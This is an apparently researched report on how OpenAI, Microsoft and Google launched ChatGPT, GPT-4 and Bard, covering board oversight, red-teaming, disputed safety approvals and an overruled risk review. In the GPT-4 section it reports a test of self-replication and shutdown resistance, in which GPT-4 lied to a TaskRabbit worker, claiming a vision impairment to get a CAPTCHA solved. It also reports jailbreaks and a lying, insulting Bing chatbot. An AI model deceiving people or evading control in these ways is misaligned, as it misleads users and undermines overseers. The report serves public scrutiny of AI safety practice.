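OpenAI soon turned the trial into a business. By mid-January 2023, about six weeks after the launch, it had opened a waiting list for a paid version, and Kahn reports that it was forecasting $200 million in revenue for the year, with ChatGPT attracting the customers. OpenAI could still have shut ChatGPT down, but by then that would have meant abandoning the industry's best-known product while Microsoft was investing billions of dollars.

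### What the board knew

In 2022 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and was supposed to hold its executives to the nonprofit's mission. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had received no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She must have meant the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also on the board.

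According to SecurityWeek, Altman told an interviewer the same month, "I disagree with her recollection of events," and added that she genuinely cared about a good outcome from advanced AI. Taylor and Summers replied at more length in The Economist, pointing out that ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which had been available for more than eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that they also argued nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's commercial success.

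Their reply bears on whether the directors needed to know, but it does not show that anyone told them. Neither man was on the board in 2022, so they could not contradict Toner from memory. They had a report from WilmerHale, a law firm that had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents to find out why the old board dismissed Altman. The simplest rebuttal would have been an email to the directors from before 30 November. Taylor and Summers instead argued from the age of the model, which makes it more likely that Toner was right about the facts. OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full findings, so outsiders can't check.

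The question came up in court two years later. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 6 May the jury watched a recording of Toner's testimony. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated her account under oath. She had seen screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed, but it helped convince her that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

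Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, testified in person the same day and confirmed the main point. Robertson and colleagues report that she said all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about "that whole massive thing" going ahead without the board being told. It was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally.

News reports differ on when the directors voiced this concern. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) places her remark while the company was preparing the launch. If the directors had objected then, they must have known about ChatGPT in advance, and Toner would be wrong. The remark, as Robertson and her colleagues report it, makes better sense as a complaint after the launch, since nobody at OpenAI was calling ChatGPT massive before 30 November. The Verge's *Zilis says she had concerns about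 Altman* also reports that the release had not been discussed with the board and that this came up at a board meeting, presumably after the release.

Zilis is a weaker witness than Toner. *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* (Gold, 2026) describes how she passed information between Musk and OpenAI's leaders for years. When Musk left the board, she asked him whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he wanted her to. She now works for his company Neuralink, has four children with him, and was for a time a plaintiff in the lawsuit. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from her earlier deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer mocked her for recovering "long-lost memories". A jury could reasonably discount what she said about Altman's character. But her account of the launch matches one Toner had already given in public,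 and Toner had no such tie to Musk.

KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines Toner's account.

Most of the evidence favours Toner, but it is harder to say how serious the omission was. Directors do not normally approve every demonstration a company puts online, and if the executives thought ChatGPT was a minor experiment, they may not have thought to tell the board. Lightcap's account weakens this defence, because he said the length of the executives' discussion showed that the topic was important. They spent a whole meeting on the question and disagreed about it, so they should surely have emailed the board.

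### Competition or misjudgement

Nearly everything known about ChatGPT's launch, from the unprepared login system to the betting pool, suggests that OpenAI badly underestimated what it was releasing. The doubts Lightcap and Brockman recall were about whether people would like the product and whether it deserved the chips. The launch is often described as the moment when OpenAI put competition ahead of safety. That would be true of the decision itself only if executives had been given a safety reason to wait and had set it aside to beat a rival, and neither man describes anything like that. Competition may well have set the date, if the reports about Anthropic are right, but the people releasing ChatGPT expected a small launch.

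OpenAI's leaders were partly to blame for the misjudgement, however. Brockman says it was obvious from the first conversation with GPT-4 that the technology would change the world, and that he saw ChatGPT as preparation for it. Altman told the public on launch day that talking to computers was going to be a big deal. People who believed this had good reason to see the launch as the start of something large, even if they expected large numbers of users to arrive only in March. They therefore had reason to tell the safety staff and the board, and to consider what Google would do next.

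Someone could have asked that question in 2022, and Amodei, who had a comparable chatbot and a much smaller company, says he did. It may also have come up at OpenAI, since Lightcap's short account of the executives' meeting doesn't cover everything they said. Minutes, if anyone took them, would show whether the executives discussed rivals at all.

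## GPT-4, a launch delayed for tests and its disputed approvals

OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, when it launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It held GPT-4 back until 14 March 2023 while it tested the model and trained it to behave better. Altman later cited this work to the US Senate as an example of the company's caution. But former colleagues say he misinformed them about what safety reviewers had approved or needed to approve, first during the delay and again the following autumn.

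### Seven months between training and launch

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, training ended in August 2022. By then GPT-4 already had most of the ability that impressed people the following spring. It scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth, and OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining. A company that cared only about being first could have sold a rough version that autumn.

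| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Training ends, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers |
| Late November 2022 | Users in India complain on a Microsoft forum about a chatbot that Microsoft is testing in Bing, its search engine |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5 |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches the Bing chatbot more widely, on a version of GPT-4 |
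| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's own staff try to break the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare to attack GPT-4 and report its faults, a practice known as red-teaming. They tested successive versions as OpenAI added safeguards.

One tester, Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to outside sources, including scientific papers, and used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). OpenAI describes a similar trial that began with a harmless leukaemia drug. The tester linked GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, checking what suppliers sold and planning a synthesis, and used them to find alternative compounds that were on sale. The supplier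 required a university address, but the chemical arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why.

Other testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about unconventional weapons. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. But its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

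OpenAI also gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. The researchers connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They then tested whether, without human help, it could use a little money and a cloud-computing account to earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. They found it ineffective at this. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

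The researchers never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. They also could not train the model further for the task, which might have made it more successful. OpenAI wrote that nobody could reliably judge these abilities in the launched model until the center had tested the final version and done this extra training. It launched GPT-4 anyway, with both still undone after seven months.

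### What changed in the model

OpenAI used the testers' findings to train GPT-4 further. The usual method rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, but the resulting model can still help with crimes or respond too cautiously to harmless questions, especially when the raters' instructions are incomplete. OpenAI therefore added what it calls rule-based reward models. A second copy of GPT-4 takes the request, the answer and a set of written rules, and classifies the answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. The training system uses that classification to reward refusals of harmful requests and useful replies to harmless ones. For example, an early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the launch version suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores and added a warning about smoking.

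| Measure | GPT-4 at launch, compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for forbidden content | 82% less often |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical ones, as OpenAI's policy requires | 29% more often |
| Producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better |
| Avoiding additions to a text it was supposed to rely on | 29 percentage points better |

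These figures all compare GPT-4 with an older, weaker model, so they reflect both better pretraining and the work after August. OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA, a public test of popular misconceptions, partly separate the two. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 straight after pretraining, and the large improvement came with the later training.

OpenAI also published pairs of answers from an early version and the launch version. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered suggestions and the launch version refused. OpenAI chose these examples itself, but it included failures. When asked for a way to get an antisemitic message past Twitter's moderators, the launch version wrote that it disliked people who follow Judaism. Users could still find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. GPT-4's confidence in an answer had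 generally matched the chance that the answer was right, but the training made the match noticeably worse.

Some of this work would have been necessary before any launch, since even the expert testers found the pretrained version hard to use. OpenAI says it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and "iteration" could include a good deal of ordinary product work. The length of the safety delay depends on how soon OpenAI could otherwise have had a version fit to sell. The delay was probably less than seven months, though the outside testing and the new refusal training suggest that it was substantial.

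### A forecast in favour of waiting longer

OpenAI's second reason for waiting resembles the one Amodei gives for withholding Claude. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it worried about "racing dynamics", in which companies hurry to match one another and lower their safety standards. It called this "acceleration risk" and cited it as one reason for the six months of work.

To understand the risk better, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how concrete signs of acceleration would be affected by changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell the model. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3 had received in 2020. OpenAI did not report how large they expected these reductions to be.

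In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. The report credits four people with the work on acceleration, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and became one of its best-known critics.

OpenAI did not wait the further six months, which would have moved the launch to about September 2023. It also did not launch quietly. It opened GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, announced business partners and streamed a live demonstration. In the system card, it argued that recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a new ability is easy for the public to use. This is a fair objection to relying on a quiet launch, but it is not a reason to reject the delay.

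OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. This secrecy could slow its rivals, but it also protected OpenAI's business, so it was a much smaller sacrifice than waiting another six months would have been.

There were still reasons to launch in March. ChatGPT had already started the race, and Anthropic opened Claude to approved users the day GPT-4 came out, so further delay might have done less good than it would have before ChatGPT's release in November. OpenAI did not make this argument when it discussed the forecast. It wrote only that the launch balanced reducing risk against useful applications and learning from users. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a prediction that counted against its decision, though less than if it had explained why it set the prediction aside.

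### Who chose the delay

In January 2023, when reporters and investors were expecting GPT-4 at any moment, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that it would come out when OpenAI was confident it could release it safely, and that the company would generally hold its technology back for longer than people would like. In May, after the launch, he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had spent over six months on evaluations, outside red-teaming and tests for dangerous abilities. The January remark deserves more weight because he made it under pressure to launch and before he knew how the launch would go. But neither statement shows that the delay was his idea, because both times he described what the company was doing.

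OpenAI may also have had a practical reason to delay GPT-4. If ChatGPT was partly a rehearsal for it, as Brockman recalled, the company was probably not ready to serve GPT-4 to a large public in the autumn of 2022, whatever the testers found.

A document from the time makes Altman look less patient. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* quotes a list of complaints that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, apparently gave Altman on 30 September 2022, about two months into the testing. She wrote that staff were under constant pressure to change priorities and do everything fast, and that she often heard from him, "We're not moving fast enough". She also complained that people at OpenAI cited a revenue target of $100 million more than any other goal, and that Altman did not mind how they reached it. The quoted complaints are about his management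 in general, and an impatient chief executive can still agree to hold back one model, but they make it harder to believe that he was the main source of caution at OpenAI.

In the system card, OpenAI uses "we" for the decision to spend the six months. Altman must at least have accepted the delay, since he ran the company and defended the delay in public. It is unclear whether he proposed it or agreed to a schedule his researchers and engineers worked out. Microsoft may also have influenced the date, because it shared responsibility for reviewing the model.

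### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft was building products on OpenAI's models, so a dangerous model could reach the public through either company. The two therefore set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the Board's procedures dated from 2021, before any law or public pledge required them. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model had to be reviewed before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably included using an OpenAI model in a Microsoft product. The reviewers' job included finding out what the model could do.

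The Board gave each company a say over the other's plans, but it was not independent, since both companies expected to profit from the models it reviewed. It could also review only what someone brought to it. That limit matters in all three disputes. None of them concerns the main launch of GPT-4, which Microsoft names among the models that went through the process.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

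In the winter of 2022, before GPT-4's release, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders.

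This is a more serious charge than Toner's complaint about ChatGPT. Altman may have thought ChatGPT too minor to mention, but with GPT-4, if Hagey is right, he raised the subject himself and was wrong about two of the three approvals. He might have misunderstood a provisional answer from the reviewers, or expected the other two approvals to follow shortly. A director hearing his report would have had no reason to suspect either possibility.

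The claim would also be easy to check against the Board's records of which features it approved, but the public evidence for it is still what insiders told a journalist. The GPT-4 system card can't settle it because OpenAI expressly excluded custom fine-tuning and image input from the card's scope. Toner has since made a broader accusation under oath. Field reports that she described a pattern of deceit by Altman, along with "manipulation" of the directors' procedures.

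OpenAI has replied in general terms, without saying whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved one enhancement or three. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection, and Taylor and Summers pointed to the WilmerHale review, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over worries about product safety. That conclusion may be correct, but directors can lose trust in a chief executive for misreporting a safety approval even if they don't believe the product is unsafe.

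### Microsoft's test in India

The dispute over India is mainly about Microsoft's conduct. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. This admission is strong evidence because it contradicts Microsoft's own denial, and it makes the use of GPT-4 in India the best-established fact in any of the three disputes.

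Altman's role is much less certain. Madhyamam reports that he did not mention the test at a board meeting and that another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Windows Central also reports that he was present and did not share the information, but notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

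Altman's silence counts against him only if he knew about the test by the time of the meeting. Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test when it began. If that includes Altman, he may have had nothing to report. But someone at OpenAI knew enough to advise against the test, and someone told McCauley about it. News of a breach like this should have reached the chief executive quickly, but the published accounts do not show when it did.

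The test also reduced the value of the delay, because Microsoft gave GPT-4 to members of the public who had not agreed to test an unreleased model while OpenAI's experts were still looking for faults in it. Futurism reports that complaints from Bing users in India about the chatbot had reached Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by late November, more than two months before the chatbot's launch in the West. According to Fortune (2023), when a user named Gupta spoke of sharing screenshots of a conversation, the bot replied that this was "a futile and desperate attempt" and called Gupta delusional or paranoid. The complaints don't identify the model behind the bot, so GPT-4 may not have produced the replies. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had run a test in India.

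In February 2023, weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to a wider public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too fast with an early version of the model. Within days the bot was insulting users and lying to them, and Microsoft limited the length of its conversations. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told a reporter unsettled by the bot that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for trials with real users, but Microsoft had already held one in India, and users there had reported much the same behaviour.

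### GPT-4 Turbo

In a video deposition that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She said she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents, in November 2023.

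Murati took part in the conversation and, as Futurism's *Under Oath* points out, described it under threat of perjury. She had also checked what Altman said about the lawyers with the one person who could confirm or deny it. This makes her account stronger than the story of the three enhancements, which reached the public through a journalist's sources.

Murati is not a neutral witness, however. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her conduct in November 2023 was hard to follow. The board dismissed Altman that month for not being consistently candid, then reinstated him within days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Field reports that Murati had passed material about Altman to Ilya Sutskever, whose 52-page memo helped persuade the directors, and that she then became the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Toner testified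 that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the dismissal. All this bears on Murati's loyalty and perhaps her judgement, but it is a weaker reason to doubt her specific memory of what two colleagues told her. Her list of complaints from 2022 also shows that she was criticising Altman to his face long before she had her own company.

Murati's testimony concerns what Altman told her, which is narrower than some headlines suggest. It does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo reached the public without a review or that the model was dangerous. She called her criticism "completely management related". Altman might have misheard a lawyer's opinion. Whether the model needed the Board's review was also a real question, because the Board reviewed models that crossed agreed thresholds, and a cheaper version of a model it had already reviewed might not have crossed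 a new one. It still counts against Altman that he presented a decision as the legal department's when, on Murati's account, its head said something different.

Musk's claims were about OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, so the jury did not have to decide whom to believe. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman argued in his defence that only such a structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

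### How the delay and the disputes fit together

OpenAI's leaders could enforce the delay of GPT-4 by not launching it, and everyone in the company could see whether the model was on sale without relying on Altman's word. The disputed approvals concerned a set of features, a partner's experiment and a cheaper version of an existing model. Few people knew whether any of these had been reviewed, and the directors and even the chief technology officer depended partly on Altman to tell them.

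OpenAI also controlled only its own launch of GPT-4. Once Microsoft had a copy, it could give users in India access while OpenAI was still testing the model. The Deployment Safety Board was meant to prevent that, but it had no practical way to stop a company that went ahead without asking.

OpenAI also came under more commercial pressure not to delay. In August 2022 it had no mass-market chatbot, and hardly anyone outside the company was waiting for GPT-4. By the time of GPT-4 Turbo it had about 100 million weekly users, developers who wanted lower prices, and several well-funded rivals. A review could now hold up a product that customers were expecting. That pressure gave Altman a reason to hope that the lawyers would say no review was necessary, though it doesn't prove that he tried to avoid the Board.

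## Bard, a launch hurried by a rival

Google had a capable chatbot in 2020, well before OpenAI or Anthropic, and for almost three years it turned down requests to release it. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It began opening Bard to the public on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive throughout, and Bard ran on a version of a model that Google had been withholding, so the decisions to withhold and to release are easier to compare than decisions by different companies.

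### The chatbots Google kept back

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, started building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena as a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They rated specificity because a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" makes sense most of the time. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, against 86% for people, and beat the existing chatbots in the test by 23 percentage points.

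The team wanted to release Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, recalled that Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

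A document from the time supports Nemade. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, a post on Google's research blog, that they were not releasing even a research demonstration, because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased. They added that Google might publish the model itself in the coming months, but it never did. Nobody writing in January 2020 could have known how ChatGPT would turn out, so the post is better evidence of motive than anything that survives from Anthropic's decision in 2022.

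Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, then joined De Freitas. They and their colleagues built a much larger successor called LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explained in *LaMDA* how they tried to make it safe. LaMDA drafts several replies, and a classifier trained on raters' judgements discards those that score too low for safety. The system then ranks the rest for quality and sends the best one. The raters worked from a list of safety objectives the team derived from Google's AI principles.

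In a separate step to check facts, LaMDA writes a draft, sends queries to a search system, a calculator or a translator, and revises the draft using the results. In one example, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, although Miró's career was over before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches found no support for this, so LaMDA dropped the claim and mentioned Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement instead.

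Even with this step, known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. Making the model larger barely improved safety. Further training helped a good deal, but the largest version still fell well short of the human raters on both safety and factual support. These results supported the executives who said in 2021 that the chatbot was below the company's standard.

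### The grounds for refusal and Pichai's part in it

De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demonstration. Fox Business reports that executives repeatedly turned them down, citing safety and fairness at least once.

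Shazeer gave a more commercial explanation. He told an interviewer that large companies worry about launching products "that can say anything" and weigh the risks against the possible gains, Business Insider (2023) reports. Google had a lot to lose, because search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and people use a search engine because they trust its answers. Staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Shazeer had left Google in frustration by the time he said this, but Pichai and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, said much the same at a staff meeting in December 2022. According to Gizmodo, they argued that a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation more than a small start-up's.

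Only part of Pichai's role is publicly known. In May 2021 he presented LaMDA at Google's annual developer conference, with two recorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. People briefed on the matter told Fox Business that researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. When De Freitas and Shazeer were about to leave later that year, he personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. Both left and founded Character Technologies, which released its chatbots to the public in 2022.

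If the unnamed sources are right about that conversation, Pichai knew what the two researchers wanted and would rather lose them than commit to it. The conversation is the closest thing to a documented decision by him on LaMDA. The accounts attribute the earlier refusals to "executives" or "leadership", and it is not known whether any of them were brought to him.

Google became slightly less strict about access to LaMDA in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference but dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused a stir inside Google. Google fired him that year, and nobody else has confirmed his account. At the conference, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that let invited users try a few LaMDA demonstrations. Google (2022) described filters for dangerous or offensive replies and techniques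 that kept each conversation on topic, and it asked users to label bad replies as offensive, off topic or untrue. According to Quartz, Pichai said he expected some offensive text to get through during testing.

By October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google was saying that getting feedback from outsiders was the most useful next step. It was moving slowly toward a public chatbot and had given no date for one.

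### Code red

By December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Pichai and Dean gave their warning about reputation the same month, so Google was defending its caution to staff while starting to abandon it.

It is less clear who declared the emergency. Fortune (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's launch had reportedly triggered it, and Bloomberg attributed it to "senior leadership". ITPro reports that Pichai ordered a sharper focus on the technology in late 2022. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had kept out of daily business for years, came back to help, according to the New York Times article archived in News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. No account reports what they told Pichai, but together they control most of Alphabet's votes, so he could hardly have ignored them if they wanted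 a chatbot quickly.

Pichai announced Bard in a blog post under his own name on 6 February, the day before Microsoft was due to present a new version of its search engine, Bing. Google was giving Bard to outside testers and planned a wide release within weeks. CNBC obtained a recording of the staff meeting on 2 March at which Pichai explained the timing. He said that once Google had decided to give Bard to outsiders for testing, "things could leak and it was important we positioned it" (Elias, 2023, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*). This explains why Google announced Bard before launching it, but not why it chose the day before Microsoft's event, since a leak was possible on any day. Jack Krawczyk, Google's product lead for Bard, told the same meeting that there was "a lot of excitement in the industry right now".

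In a promotional demonstration for the announcement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although astronomers had taken such a picture years before the telescope launched. Alphabet's shares fell almost 9%, cutting the company's market value by roughly $100 billion. Google had built LaMDA's search step to catch this kind of plausible mistake. It had also picked the example itself and had time to check it.

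Investors were probably reacting to more than a wrong answer about astronomy. Elias reads the fall in the share price as disappointment with Google's response to Microsoft, and Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, connects it with fears that chatbots would replace search. If investors sold because Google looked slow and clumsy, a further delay would have made matters worse. The fall gave Pichai a financial reason to finish the launch just when the error had given him a technical reason to wait.

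Employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". The following week, CMSWire reports, Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard and reminded them that the first product is not always the best. At the March meeting, one employee described the effort as a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy. Pichai laughed and said he disagreed with the premise because Google had been working on AI for a long time. Another employee asked what had gone wrong in February. Pichai passed the question to Krawczyk, who replied that Bard "has not launched".

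### Nadella's new Bing

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was much more open about competing. He presented the new Bing on 7 February and told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. The remark was partly showmanship and does not prove that he chose the date to provoke Google, but it leaves little doubt that he wanted to start a race. Amodei says he withheld Claude because he was afraid of starting one.

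He had good commercial reasons. Bing had a small share of the search market, so a chatbot that annoyed some of its users would do Microsoft little harm, and every user it won from Google would be a gain. Google had most of the market, and each chatbot answer might replace a page of profitable advertisements. Shazeer's balance of risks and gains therefore differed between the two companies, even though their technology was similar.

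Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of people from a waiting list. In a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened or insulted other users. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day because the model's behaviour deteriorated in long sessions. It later relaxed the limits.

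The episode partly supports Nadella's approach, because Microsoft found a fault in public and contained it within days, with no known serious injury. But users in India had complained of similar behaviour months earlier, and Microsoft could have set the limits before the launch. It is not known whether those complaints reached Nadella.

Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, as Fox Business notes, though they attracted far less attention than Google's. By mid-February both companies had new evidence that such chatbots made things up. Google had also seen a rival's chatbot misbehave at length, but it kept its plan to launch within weeks.

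### The overruled evaluation

The fullest account of what happened inside Google before the launch is a Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. The workers said that Google's leaders became more willing to take risks in December 2022 and decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment, an approach that had just worked for OpenAI.

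That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold the AI principles. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Gennai told the group that child safety would still need 100%, but that some compromises might be necessary elsewhere to release products faster. For fairness, or freedom from bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, rather than the 99% the group would otherwise have aimed for.

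| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Gennai tells reviewers that lower scores for fairness may be acceptable |
| 6 February 2023 | Pichai announces Bard, with a wide release planned within weeks |
| February | An employee writes "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch"; nearly 7,000 people view the message |
| 2 March | Pichai tells staff that Google will call Bard experimental "when we launch" |
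| March | Reviewers conclude that Bard is not ready and could cause harm; Gennai reportedly overrules them |
| 21 March | Google begins opening Bard to the public |

Staff who tested Bard before the launch found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people saw the February message, though some writers have treated that figure as the number who objected. Insurance Journal says only that many of the readers agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Other employees thought Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

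In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They then "determined it was appropriate to move forward" with a limited experimental launch, along with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

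An unnamed former high-level employee gave a harsher version in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The employee alleged that reviewers had said the product was unsafe and that Google should not turn it on, and that Gennai edited their responses before sending the product to leadership.

Bloomberg's sources and the former employee agree that the reviewers judged Bard unfit for release, whereas Gennai, in her statement, mentions only the risks they listed. She and the former employee agree that the matter then went to more senior people, but they differ over what those people read. If Gennai only added risks, the leaders received a longer list of dangers than her team had written, but her statement leaves open whether the document still included the sentence saying that Bard was not ready. An executive who reads only a list of risks may reasonably approve a launch with precautions, but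 if he reads that the reviewers said no, he has to explain why he disagrees. Google could settle the question by publishing both the original evaluation and the version Gennai sent up, but it has published neither.

The reviewers were already in a weak position. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products at Google were almost entirely voluntary, apart from research papers, the cloud business and a few sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. In January Google had laid off at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs. Safety staff said they had been told not to get in the way of the new tools.

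### How far the decision was Pichai's

In the statement, Gennai attributed the final decision to a group of senior leaders but named none of them. Pichai may have belonged to the group, approved its decision afterwards, or let it stand. No published document shows that he read the evaluation or knew it existed.

By the time Google's reviewers delivered their judgement in March, Pichai had left the company's senior leaders little room to refuse the launch. On 6 February he had promised the public a wide release, and on 2 March he talked to staff about how Google would describe Bard "when we launch". Deciding not to launch would have meant withdrawing the chief executive's promise a month after the share price fell almost 9%. The senior leaders could still add disclaimers and guardrails, and they did.

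Pichai's responsibility for the hurry is well documented. He announced Bard, defended the timing in his own words and set the expectation that it would soon be available. His responsibility for overriding the reviewers is not well documented, and someone else may have decided what to do about the evaluation under the deadline he had set.

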